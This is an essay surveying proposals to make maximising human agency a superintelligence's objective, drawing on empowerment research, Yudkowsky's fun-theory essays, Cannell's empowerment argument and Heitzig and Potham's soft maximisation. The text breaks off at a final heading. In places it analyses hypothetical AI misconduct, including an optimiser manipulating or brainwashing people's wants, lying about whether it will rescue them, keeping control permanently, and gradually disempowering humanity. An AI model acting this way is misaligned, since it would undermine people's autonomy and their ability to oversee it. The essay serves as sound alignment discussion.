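# Maximising human agency as the goal of a superintelligence: what it would require and how it could go wrong

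## What would it mean to make human agency a superintelligence's goal?

One proposed goal for a superintelligent AI is to maximise human agency, which means it would try to expand what people can choose and do. Rival proposals would have it make people happy, satisfy their preferences, or follow a fixed list of values. The literature on the agency proposal is small and consists of a line of mathematical work, a few essays about what a good far future would be like, and some forum posts. Because nobody has built a superintelligence, most of the arguments rely on thought experiments and formal models with a few agents.

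Superintelligence here means an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. The usual account of how one could arise comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who called the process an "intelligence explosion". As Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises it, a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and so on until human intelligence was left far behind. The post-singularity future is the period after superintelligence exists and technology has changed faster than people could have managed alone. For the agency proposal, the speed of this change matters less than the resulting gap in ability, because people would live beside a mind that does almost everything better than they do, and it is not obvious what would remain for them to decide.

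The idea has several origins. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) proposed a measure of how much control an animal or robot has: the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry about the future state of the world (in their version, about what its own sensors will later register). They meant it as something a creature would seek for itself. Yudkowsky's essays on "fun theory", the question of what would make life worth living once technology can solve nearly any problem, include *Amputation of Destiny* (29 December 2008) and *Free to Optimize* (2 January 2009). The latter asks how a far stronger mind could help people without taking their lives out of their hands. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) applied the 2005 measure to people, arguing that a safe AI need only empower them instead of itself. It credited Franzmeyer and colleagues with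 an earlier test of the idea on simple simulated agents. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) provided full objective functions for an AI that serves a whole population. Their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) worked out which assumptions determine the form of these functions.

### Objectives and maximisers

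An objective is the standard by which an AI ranks the outcomes it could bring about. Engineers often write it as a utility function, a rule that gives each situation a number. A chess program that scores positions by the chance of winning has winning as its objective, whether or not it has feelings about winning. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes optimisation as the ability to squeeze the future into regions that rank high in one's preferences. This ability comes in degrees, and a very strong optimiser leaves little of the future to chance or to anybody else.

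A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, so it never settles for a score that is good enough. It gives no weight to anything the score leaves out, and will sacrifice any amount of it for the slightest gain. A helper that merely values something behaves differently. For example, a teacher who values her pupils' independence also cares whether they are safe or tired, and at some point she stops trying to make them more independent.

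Human help also leaves people some agency because human helpers are not very good at helping. Yudkowsky points out that a human helper will not have found and used every connection between action and result that the person being helped could have used, so some remain for that person to use. A superintelligence might leave none. The difference between valuing agency and maximising it therefore matters a great deal for a superintelligence, though it hardly matters for a teacher. An agency maximiser is an AI that picks whatever actions make a *measure* of human agency as high as possible. That measure is at best a proxy, and it can stop matching actual agency when an AI optimises it hard.

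### Agency, and what it is not

Agency is a person's capacity to form aims, choose among real options and thereby change what happens. A person can lack one of these and still have the others. A prisoner in solitary confinement may have detailed plans but no options to choose from. A voter in a rigged election can choose among several candidates but has no influence on who governs. Someone whose upbringing never let them imagine a different life may have many options but no aim that would lead them to take any of them.

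The word "real" excludes options that differ in name but lead to the same result. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if we judge them by which page is showing afterwards. Counting the available actions can therefore overstate how much control a person has. A related term, autonomy, means that a person's aims and choices are their own and not the product of manipulation or compulsion. A compulsive gambler with a large fortune has many ways to use it but lacks autonomy, because the compulsion determines which one he chooses.

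Formal work handles options and effects much better than aims. Heitzig and Potham define power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Their AI is "goal-agnostic", meaning that it forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have. It does need a model of how a person would act *if* they had a given goal, but the mathematics doesn't cover how people come to have goals, which is a serious gap if the AI can influence what people want.

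Agency differs from happiness, because a person can have either without the other. Agency includes the power to make oneself miserable, and an AI could keep someone contented who wrongly believes that they are running their own life. Yudkowsky's objection to this sort of arrangement is that people can have preferences about the world as well as about their own states of mind, including a preference to actually steer their own lives.

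Satisfied preferences come closer, but an AI could predict what a person wants and deliver it without the person doing anything. An AI built to satisfy preferences also has to find out what they are. In an "assistance game", a standard formal model of such an AI, the AI starts out unsure of a person's utility function and learns about it by interacting with them. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes there is a true utility function that the AI can identify, whereas human goals change and observers cannot reliably pin them down. Their AI instead keeps many goals within reach, whichever one the person turns out to have, but it may waste effort on goals that nobody would ever pursue. They accept that a compromise is possible, in which the AI starts out ignorant and gradually gives more weight to the goals that people seem to hold.

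Maximising a person's power also differs from obeying them, as a worked case from Heitzig and Potham shows. A person wants an AI to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order one time in ten. Each step of delay costs 1% of the value of getting the right result. If the AI obeys the first order it hears, the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted is about 0.89 by their formula. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts over whenever order and confirmation disagree, the figure rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because it adds delay and false starts. So the AI asks once and then does as it was told, since refusing outright would put the person's goal out of reach. It obeys because obeying serves the person's power to get things done, and it puts that power first when the two conflict.

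### The field and the house

*Optimizing for Agency?*, a question Michael Soareverix posted on the forum LessWrong on 14 February 2024, describes what this might look like in a world that a superintelligence has already taken over. Every intelligent being, including animals, has a domain of control around it that extends until it meets another being's domain. Inside that domain, the AI grants requests. If a hungry person asks for a burrito, a drone delivers one. If a person walking across a field decides that a house should stand there, construction robots start building it at once.

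Suppose one person wants a house built in a field and another wants the field left as it is. The AI does not choose between them. It tries to protect the agency of both, and it may not manipulate them, because that would reduce their agency, so the two end up negotiating. They might agree to build the house on another site, or to build it in the field and give the second person some land. In general, the AI will help anyone do whatever they want, except reduce the agency of others.

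In Soareverix's scenario, both people leave the negotiation with their agency still at its maximum. Taken literally, this cannot be right. Before the second person arrived, the first could have had a house on the field simply by deciding to, but now that takes the second person's consent. The settlement may be the best one available, and both may be content with it, but each has less control over the field than they would have had alone. The instruction to maximise agency also doesn't determine how much control each should give up. In the scenario, the two people's domains determine this, but Soareverix gives no rule for where those domains end, and so no way to decide, for example, whether a wish about a distant field counts as much as a wish about the field next door.

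The burrito raises a different doubt, since the person contributes only a wish. Yudkowsky imagined nearly the opposite kind of help. He argued in *Free to Optimize* that people will pray to anything that resembles a god, but nobody prays to gravity. Instead, people learn how gravity works and use it for their own purposes. The least harmful help he could think of was therefore a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for people to exploit together, with no further interference from a godlike power. In his essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, the superintelligence sets up such a world, fades into the background, and vanishes when nobody needs it. Both writers describe an AI that serves human agency, but Soareverix's carries out wishes, while Yudkowsky's leaves people to do the work themselves in a world where their efforts achieve more.

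Soareverix also suggests training the AI in simulation on language models that imitate people, each with a set of options. The AI would learn to widen each model's options without narrowing any other's. This uses the number of open options as a proxy for agency, and the earlier example of the turned page shows one way that proxy can fail.

### Preserving, increasing and maximising

"Make human agency the goal" can mean at least three things: preserve agency at today's level, increase it, or maximise it. An objection to one may not apply to the others.

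Preserving agency means treating its present level as a floor. The AI pursues some other objective, such as curing diseases, but must not let human agency drop. Heitzig and Potham mention two ways of writing this constraint with their measure of long-term human power. One requires that the measure never decrease over time, and the other that it never fall below its starting value. Under the first rule, every gain becomes the new floor, so the AI could not withdraw a tool it had given people if doing so lowered the measure, even if providing the tool had been a mistake. The second rule would allow the measure to fall after a gain, as long as it stayed at or above its starting value. Heitzig and Potham warn that either rule can be impossible to satisfy. If an unforeseen earthquake reduces people's options whatever the AI does, no permitted action remains. A floor also doesn't require the AI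 to improve on the present, so someone living under a dictatorship would keep only as much agency as the dictatorship allows.

Increasing agency means raising it from its current level, and slowing down or stopping when other things begin to matter more. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise something similar, that an AI could use their measures to increase human power sustainably and manage its distribution fairly. This version sounds the most reasonable of the three, but someone must decide how much agency is enough and what it should give way to. That decision depends on other human values, and the proposal was attractive largely because the AI would not need a list of them.

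Maximising agency has no stopping point, so every limit on human choice becomes something to remove, including fatigue and mortality. Soareverix worries that people might find themselves unable to sleep or die. Heitzig and Potham, who have specified the objective in the most detail, recommend soft maximisation instead of full maximisation. The AI is more likely to choose actions that score higher, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours higher scores. If one action scores one bit better than another, the AI is $2^{\beta}$ times as likely to choose it, which means twice as likely when $\beta = 1$ and about a thousand times as likely when $\beta = 10$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the AI becomes certain to choose the better action.

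Heitzig and Potham want $\beta$ finite for two reasons. The AI's model of the world may be wrong, and the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which full maximisation could push into a bad state without lowering the score. But a low $\beta$ is also dangerous, because the AI will often take actions that the measure correctly scores as disempowering. With two actions one bit apart and $\beta = 1$, it picks the worse one a third of the time, which is a lot for a system that may be running much of the world. They leave the value of $\beta$ open. The behaviour they derive in the 2026 paper comes from toy models, most of them with a single human, so it is still unknown whether any value avoids both dangers at the scale of a superintelligence.

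## Why choose agency rather than happiness or satisfied preferences?

The most practical argument for agency is that an AI could help people without first learning what makes them happy or what they want. Other arguments concern moral change, the effect of an obedient AI on the people it obeys, and whether running one's own life is good in itself. The arguments do not all support the same kind of agency, and the last one counts against the kind that is easiest to measure.

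### Helping without knowing what people value

Someone who wants to write novels and someone who wants to breed horses have different aims, but both do better if they are healthy, have money and keep their options open. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals share many intermediate steps. The idea is best known as a warning that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to gather power. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell sees it as a reason for hope too, because if power serves almost any goal, an AI that gives power to people helps them whatever their goals are.

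He supports this with an account of how human drives evolved. Natural selection favours having descendants, but a person reproduces roughly thirty years after birth, or about 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms. A brain that runs on 20 watts cannot plan explicitly over such a span. Evolution therefore made animals seek control over their surroundings, a more immediate goal that helps them leave descendants. Cannell thinks the drives for knowledge, status and even fun grow out of the drive for control, with sex as the main exception.

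The step from people to machines runs through four statements, and Cannell claims that at least one of them must be true:

- Instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments.
- A rough drive for empowerment is no use to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most tasks.
- An AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- A selfish AGI differs from an altruistic one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

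Cannell finds the first three statements implausible and accepts the fourth. He argues that a selfish AGI would already have to predict possible futures, find itself in them and estimate how much power it has there, and that an altruistic one would do the same calculation for somebody else. A commenter on the essay correctly objected that all four statements could be false. Convergence could hold, the drive could be useful, and the system could model other people well, yet making it altruistic could still be much harder than changing whose power it calculates. Cannell himself wrote in the discussion that much of the challenge seems to lie in getting the AI to identify the right people in the futures it predicts.

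He also gave the claim a mathematical form. Let $V(w_t)$ be how good the world is at time $t$ by a person's own values, and $P(w_t)$ how much power the person then has. A planner $f$ picks the course of events with the highest total, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes each later step count for less. Then, for a wide class of values,

$$f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1.$$

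As the planner becomes more patient (as $\gamma$ approaches 1), a plan for power comes closer to a plan for what the person values. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per year, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 0.5% of its value. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it counts for about 60%.

The experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, as Cannell describes it, fits this pattern. In a simple grid world, an assistant tried to help another agent without knowing its goal. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it opened a door and moved aside so the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because going in seemed to reduce the other agent's options.

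But a long horizon does not solve everything, because convergence holds while people gather means and is much less useful once they start using them. Suppose a woman saves for thirty years to build a boat and sail it round the world. For most of that time, the plan for the boat and the plan for power are both to save. They diverge when she spends the money, which a planner that counted only power would have kept.

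### Fun and suffering

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, rejects Cannell's account of human drives. In earlier comments on Cannell's essay, he distinguished two ways to read it. People might be born wanting empowerment and then learn that status and fun are ways to get it. Or they might be born wanting status and fun for their own sake, because ancestors with those wants tended to gain power and have more children. Byrnes accepts only the second reading, because infants cannot work out which actions will empower them, and a man with a quick temper may benefit from his reputation for revenge without ever having thought about it. If people want fun and relief from suffering as ends in themselves, an AI with an empowerment objective would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

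Cannell responds that infants do learn by seeking control. He argues that babies learn to influence their parents through the same signal that they use to learn to move their limbs, because what the parents believe affects what the baby can do. He concludes that children learn to seek status very early and are not born seeking it. The two also disagree about why people like paintings of rivers and trees.

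Byrnes's objection holds even if he is wrong about infants. Suppose a girl takes up the violin because it wins her praise, and at forty she plays alone because she loves the music. Her original motive is no reason to treat her playing now as a bid for influence. An AI that gave up her evenings of music to get her more money and connections would be working against something she wants, whether that desire came from evolution or from her parents.

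Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Cannell's essay, thought the AI would work against people's aims more actively. Using power often uses it up, so an AI whose goal is to make someone powerful has a reason to stop them using that power. The easiest person to empower would be one who wanted nothing but power, so the AI could try to make people like that. Steiner compared this to rivers that all run into one ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. In Byrnes's example, an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and hands them over to someone on Tuesday has helped. If it instead spends Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power, they may also be more powerful from Tuesday on, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would distinguish the two cases.

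Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could create wealth for people far more efficiently than any brainwashed person could create it for themselves. This argument rests on efficiency, so it would fail if brainwashing became easy. Elsewhere in the essay he describes using clever words to nudge people towards empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit", and he concedes that the AI might want to make people as patient as itself.

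Cannell conceded the point about short-term wants. An AI whose only goal was someone's empowerment would never favour their spending \$100 on a nice meal. He now holds that empowerment is a good guide only to people's long-term wants and that an AI should learn their short-term wants directly, which is why the title says "almost". He thinks empowerment leaves out little, because an evening out with friends also buys social standing, and a submarine trip buys knowledge and a good story. His example of a pure exception is an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

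The exception is larger than that because, as a commenter pointed out, somebody has to decide where the short term ends. An AI that looks only a little way ahead protects trivial options, while one that looks very far ahead never lets anyone spend their savings. Relief from suffering also falls partly within the exception Cannell conceded. Severe pain limits what people can do, so an agency maximiser would usually treat it, but it would have no reason to treat an ache that a person could work and plan through for forty years. Anyone who thinks ending such pain is among the best things an AI could do will still want the AI to know what people feel and want, even though maximising agency was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

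### Leaving moral questions open

Suppose the legislators of 1750 had built a superintelligence and given it their values. Many of them accepted slavery, and the AI could have kept slavery going long after people had turned against it. Writers on AI call it value lock-in when a technology fixes values so firmly that nobody can change them later. A list of values drawn up today might contain mistakes that are just as bad and as hard for the people writing it to see.

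An AI that maximised agency would leave such questions to the people alive at the time. Cannell adds that human values drift, so a small error in an AI's model of them grows over the years. An AI that allows for this uncertainty has to prepare for a very wide range of possible future values, and power is useful under nearly all of them. He also argues that the values least connected with empowerment are the most likely to change as people alter their minds and bodies, so they would be the most dangerous to fix in place.

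This is a better argument against a fixed list than against an AI that keeps learning what people want, since that AI can adjust when their wants change. Byrnes also objected that the values Cannell expects to drift are the ones that determine what the future contains. People might have equal power in two futures, and use it in one to build a varied and tolerant civilisation and in the other to turn all available matter into machinery for producing pleasure. An AI that cared only about agency would have no preference between them until people began to lose power. Byrnes accepts that values will change, but he wants the new ones to keep something of the old ones.

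Cannell replied that competition will favour values related to power, even among people who are no longer biological, and that he expects a vast and varied civilisation to result. An AI that empowers people would therefore only push them towards values that competition would push them towards anyway. But a prediction that these values will win gives us no reason to welcome that outcome.

Maximising agency would settle some moral questions too. A superintelligence with this goal would have to decide how far a religious community may bind its descendants to its way of life, and it would count a monk's vow of obedience as a loss even if the monk thinks obedience better than choice. It would also have to decide which options are meaningful and how much one person may restrict another. These are moral judgments, and a superintelligence could lock them in as firmly as any others. Still, a rule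 that protects choice settles fewer questions than a full list of values. How much that matters depends on whether moral change is sometimes progress. If it is, keeping it possible is very important. If it is only drift, later values will be no better than present ones, and the case for leaving the questions open rests on the idea that future people are entitled to answer them.

### What an obedient AI does to people's intentions

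An AI that learns what people want avoids the fixed list, and a good deal of safety research has aimed at something like it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) call an AI "intent-aligned" if it tries to satisfy a person's goals or intentions. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, they argue that such an AI would wear down human agency even if it worked as planned and never sought power for itself.

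They object that people form intentions partly in response to their surroundings, whereas researchers usually treat intentions as coming from the person alone, with the AI responding to them. An AI that advises somebody every day is a large part of those surroundings. It learns to recommend whatever the person will judge acceptable, which may not be what is good for them. Simple wants are also easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so over many rounds of advice an AI could learn to make people's wants simpler and more predictable. For example, an AI careers adviser whose client is torn between medicine, music and farming will have an easier job next year if she has stopped thinking about music and farming. People might not notice this happening, because they can feel in control when they are not.

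Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which simple learning agents recommended actions to a person. Chance biases in the interaction could grow into a loss of agency. Agents that could affect the person's values changed them drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These results show that the loss can happen in a toy model. Mitelut and colleagues make the stronger claim that intent-aligned systems converge on it by design, but that depends on how the AI evaluates outcomes. If an AI gets credit for satisfying whatever people want later, it gains by changing what they will want. An AI that judged each plan by what the person wanted before the plan began would have no such incentive, though it might still change people's wants by accident.

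Their remedy is to score agency separately from the AI's other goals, so that it is an explicit part of what the AI optimises. They define agency as the future availability of goals that lead to well-being, together with the ability to reach them. Each goal $g_i$ has a value $f(g_i)$, and a person's agency is the sum of these values. With a simple sum, a large gain on one goal could make up for the complete loss of another, so they multiply the new value of any goal that has got worse by a penalty factor $\zeta_i$. The AI adds the resulting agency score to its ordinary reward and picks the action with the highest total.

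The penalty has no effect when a person loses a goal completely, which is the case that motivated it. For example, two goals might be worth 5 each, with a penalty factor of 0.5. If an action changes their values to 12 and 2, the penalty halves the 2, so the action scores 12 + 1 = 13 instead of 14. But if an action changes them to 12 and 0, halving the 0 makes no difference, and the action scores 12 with or without the penalty. That is still higher than the score of 10 for leaving things alone.

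The definition also brings back a problem that Cannell hoped to avoid. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, so somebody has to know which goals those are. They think AIs must increasingly judge how actions affect agency, because people cannot foresee the consequences well enough. In a footnote, they suggest that AIs that choose people's goals for them might be safer than AIs that pursue the goals people choose. Such an AI would be protecting people's well-being, and their agency would matter only as far as it contributed to that.

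### Did most people ever have control?

The gradual disempowerment thesis describes how whole societies could suffer a similar loss without any AI rebelling. AIs would take over more and more jobs and eventually the economy, while people would have less and less economic influence and say in decisions, until everyone depended on what the AIs decided.

One reply is that most people have very little control to lose. If someone with an ordinary job resigns, a similar person takes their place. Their purchases do not move prices, and their vote almost never decides an election. Algorithms they don't understand choose much of what they watch, and they had no say in whether smartphones were introduced. Most people are still reasonably happy, and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies. It may matter little to them whether a human banker or a trading system decides their economic fortunes.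 They might even gain from the change, as the descendants of aristocrats did when they lost most of their families' political power but were also freed from the risk of smallpox.

This is right about individuals, but it leaves out what they can do together. Ten million votes can remove a government, even though one vote changes almost nothing. An employer can easily replace one worker, but not everyone in a general strike. Governments and firms pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need their work and taxes, which they would need much less if AIs did the work. People's comfort would then depend on whether AIs chose to respect human property or to be charitable. People might get nothing if a single AI controlled everything and did not care about them.

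If most people are content despite having little control over the large forces in their lives, the control they care about is probably over personal matters, such as how they spend their time and bring up their children. An AI that gave everyone a slightly larger say in the world economy but took over running their households would leave them worse off.

### The Culture and its Minds

Yudkowsky argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that people with no control would lose something even if they were happy. His example is the Culture, the society in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. The Culture's human citizens are healthy and as good-looking as they choose to be, have glands that release drugs on command, and live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligences called Minds run its main ships and population centres. When a citizen wants something, they ask a Mind how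 to get it, and the Mind provides it.

Yudkowsky complains that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch and doesn't obviously need the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. The Culture has a mission to improve less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do that better and faster than people could. He thinks small roles that a Mind could fill in a moment don't give people a purpose.

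Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a world with the same technology, health, lifespan, wealth, freedom and opportunity, but without any Minds. Anyone who prefers that world must value something besides these goods, since both worlds contain them equally. His imaginary opponent objects that nobody could have the wealth without the Minds, and Yudkowsky replies that the Minds are then a drawback people accept to get the wealth. The thought experiment shows that being overshadowed by superintelligences is a drawback, but not how serious it is. A parent whose child had an otherwise incurable disease would presumably accept the Minds to get a cure.

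Yudkowsky wants existing people to grow more intelligent at a pace that is good for them, perhaps until they become Minds themselves. In the meantime, he would keep superintelligences from competing with them. A commenter on the essay doubted that this would work, because among six billion people somebody will want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. Another commenter argued that human societies need something like the Minds to protect them from people who would seize power.

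The Culture is also an awkward case for anyone who wants to maximise agency by counting options, because an AI that did so might build something very like it. The Culture's citizens can have nearly anything they ask for, so by that measure they are among the most empowered people in fiction. But according to Yudkowsky, they have no need for their own strength and face no challenges with lasting consequences. The results of their very complicated games change little in their lives. One admirer of Cannell's essay had a similar reservation, that power is better when people win it for themselves and that there must always be something left to strive for.

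### Are people fit to run the world?

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that human control is worth having. Some people on LessWrong disagree. They think humans are unfit to run the world and always will be, unless someone changes them so much that they are no longer recognisably human. If they are right, AI's benefits and dangers depend equally on restricting human agency.

They mainly object to comparing a superintelligence to a parent, who keeps broken glass away from a small child and steps back as the child grows up. We know from long experience that children grow up, but people have been calling for greater wisdom since the earliest written records, with little success. Any progress may owe more to better material conditions and better institutions, and institutions work partly by restricting people. No adult today is free to do whatever they like to others. A superintelligence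 might allow people more freedom than present laws do, but it could not responsibly promise not to intervene while somebody destroyed the world.

The argument also works for someone who cares only about agency. A superintelligence would probably run things better than human institutions by any measure, including how much freedom each individual has, so individuals might have less freedom if it handed control to humanity as a whole. An AI that maximised individual agency would then have a reason to stay in charge permanently, which would leave people free in every way except that they could not govern themselves.

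Defenders of human agency reply that people have not had a fair chance to become wiser. Psychologists have studied the mind in detail for little more than a century, and good teaching has to suit the individual, but few people can now expect such teaching. The defenders cite twin studies that attribute about 30% of the variation in IQ to environment, although IQ is a poor measure of wisdom. A better reply is that human rule and rule by a benevolent god are not the only options, and that people would have to build the god. If people are too foolish to run the world, there seems little reason to trust them to build an AI that will run it for them. Giving AI control only where people clearly do worse may be safer than giving it control of everything.

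Laws against murder restrict the murderer's agency, but someone who values agency can support them because they protect the victim's. Human foolishness is therefore a good reason to limit what people can do to each other, but a weaker reason to take over decisions that mostly affect the person making them. Defenders of maximising agency give two reasons to leave those decisions to that person. First, many people value making their own choices, so an AI that cared about their values would have to give this some weight, as one value among several. Second, even a superintelligence has limited computing power, and people are in some ways closer to their own values than any outside observer is, so it may be more efficient to help them find their own way to happiness than to work out what each of them wants and do it for them. This second reason gets weaker as the AI gets better at predicting people.

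## Can a human decision matter when a superintelligence can predict it?

A superintelligence might know what someone will decide before they have thought about it, and might then arrange their surroundings to suit its own plans. The decision still matters if what happens depends on what the person chooses. For example, a wife who knows that her husband will order the soup has not taken the choice away from him, but she would if she told the kitchen to bring him soup whatever he ordered.

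Surveys suggest that most people think a decision can be free even if it was predicted. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) gave participants stories about future brain scans that predict every decision perfectly. Most participants thought that people would still have free will, unless the technology also allowed manipulation. *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* (Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols, 2017) reused the stories and analysed answers from 102 Americans. In one version, scientists foresee how a woman, Jill, will vote, and in the other they cause her vote. Of the people who read about the prediction, 94% said that Jill chose freely, compared with none of those who read about the manipulation.

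Rose and colleagues doubted that the people who called the predicted vote free had really accepted the prediction. Of these people, 84% also said that Jill could have changed her mind once she knew how she was going to vote, and 69% said that she could have voted differently even after the brain activity used to predict her vote. They may have imagined that the scientists could be wrong about Jill, so we can learn little from their answers about how people would feel living alongside a mind that always predicted them correctly. Neither story covers an AI that leaves Jill's brain alone and changes the world around her.

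### A small gift and a large one

*Free to Optimize* describes such an AI, whose goal is for a woman named Anna to end up with at least \$1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn \$999,750 without help, so it gives her \$250 and then leaves her alone. Anna works as she always would have and ends up with \$1,000,000. The AI seems to have interfered very little, since it supplied only 0.025% of the money, but it would have given her the whole \$1,000,000 if it had forecast that she would do nothing.

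Now suppose the AI gives everyone \$1,000,000, whatever they are going to do. Anna earns her \$999,750 on top and ends up with \$1,999,750. Yudkowsky sides with the view that this AI interferes with her life less, although it gives her four thousand times as much. The table shows why, and includes another of his cases, an AI that wants Anna to have exactly \$1,999,750.

| The AI's policy | Anna's total if she works | Anna's total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
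|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up: bring her to at least \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Flat gift: \$1,000,000 to everyone | \$1,999,750 | \$1,000,000 | \$999,750 |
| Exact sum: bring her to \$1,999,750 | \$1,999,750 | \$1,999,750 | \$0 |

An outcome is counterfactually dependent on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Under the flat gift, Anna's total depends on her work, because she would lose \$999,750 by staying idle. Under the top-up, it doesn't, because earning $e$ dollars leaves her with $\max(e,\ 1{,}000{,}000)$, which is the same for any $e$ up to a million. The total still depends on work for people who can earn more than that. Someone able to earn \$1,200,000 would get nothing from this AI if they worked, but would end up \$200,000 richer than if they had stayed idle.

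If Anna works, the exact-sum AI and the flat-gift AI both give her \$1,000,000, so she could not tell them apart by what they did for her. They differ in what they would have done if she had chosen differently.

One objection to this result holds the gift fixed. Once the AI has handed over \$250 and left, Anna will have only \$250 unless she works, so her work seems to be worth \$999,750, as it is under the flat gift. Yudkowsky's answer draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put \$1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Players who take only the closed box treat its contents as depending on their decision, even though the predictor has already acted. By the same reasoning, if Anna had decided not to work, the gift would have been \$1,000,000.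 People who reject this reasoning can still accept the table for an AI that stays until Anna has finished working and then makes up any shortfall, because the totals would be the same without any prediction.

A commenter on the essay objected that Anna's future still depends on her. If she works, she has a career and a small gift, and if she does nothing, she has a fortune and a life of idleness. That is true, so we always have to ask *which* outcome depends on a choice. The top-up AI takes away Anna's control over how rich she is, but not over how she spends her days. She may hardly mind if she is a surgeon who loves surgery, but if she took a job she dislikes for the money, the AI has made her work pointless.

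### Wanting not to be steered too closely

Yudkowsky accepts the seemingly odd consequence that someone may object to a helper because of how it reached its decision, even when it did exactly what a welcome helper would have done. If Anna wanted a cure for cancer, she would not care who found it or how, but when she wants to make her own way in life, how she gets there is part of what she wants. An AI that serves her has to respect that, even if her preferences then depend on the details of the AI's own reasoning. He counts the desire not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent" as part of human morality.

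*Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* goes much further. Its author strongly values individual and group autonomy, and thinks that creating superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe, even if they were aligned with human intentions.

Yudkowsky's preference is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to every outcome. Most parents would rather their child's survival did not depend on how well they remember first aid. Respecting the preference can also be expensive. A helper with limited resources could top up thousands of people like Anna for the price of one flat gift.

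Governments face a milder version of the same choice. One commenter on the essay wanted fixed rules for how much an unemployed person gets, rather than an official deciding what amount would be good for them. Another suggested an unconditional income, which works like the flat gift. A benefit that tops everyone up to a minimum works like the top-up AI, because anyone whose wages are below the minimum loses a dollar of benefit for each extra dollar they earn.

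### An AI that never has to step in

If Anna had earned \$1,000,000 herself, the top-up AI would have given her nothing. It is hard to call that interference, yet she would still have ended up with at least \$1,000,000 whatever she did. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) used a similar case to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. He waits, and will use a threat, hypnosis or tampering with Jones's brain only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

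This is a claim about responsibility, and Frankfurt grants that it is not up to Jones which action he performs. Jones has autonomy because the decision came from his own reasons, but he lacks agency over the outcome because he has only one real option. A superintelligence could be ready to intervene in everyone's decisions, as Black is in Jones's. It might truthfully say that it had never interfered with anyone, even though nothing it cared about depended on what people chose.

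Philosophers still argue about whether the case makes sense. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that it needs a mechanism that could cause a person to perform an action he cannot avoid, and that this is inconsistent with our concept of action. If she is right, Black may be able to make the result happen, but he cannot make Jones perform the action. That might matter a great deal in court, but it would not give Jones any more influence over the result.

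### Help that people count on

Yudkowsky sees two dangers in help from a much stronger mind. The help may be so strong that a good outcome no longer depends on a person's own choices, as with the top-up. Or people may believe the help is so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength. *Free to Optimize* illustrates the second danger with a child who has a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. The child could still do plenty, but has little reason to start. Not every child with too much help gives up, and Yudkowsky thinks genes matter here as well as upbringing.

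The flat gift keeps the link between choice and outcome but may make Anna work less. Her work would still add \$999,750, but she may not bother when she already has \$1,000,000. If the AI kept the top-up secret, Anna could go on working as hard as ever, but her work would add nothing to her total.

An AI could try to keep people making an effort by claiming that it would never rescue anyone, then doing so in an emergency. Yudkowsky remarks that a similar trick did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who each ran the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie better, but the lie would still go against people's wish to steer their own lives. Yudkowsky is also wary of altering people so that they keep trying even when they know help will come, and would first look for ways to change their environment.

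The obvious remaining option is for the superintelligence to help less. One commenter pointed out that people despair when life is too hard, and wanted to be able to occasionally rest somewhere easier. Nobody knows how much help a population can receive before most people stop trying. Children with trust funds are a poor guide to a world in which nobody has to work, because they grow up surrounded by adults who do.

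### Physics carries out every decision too

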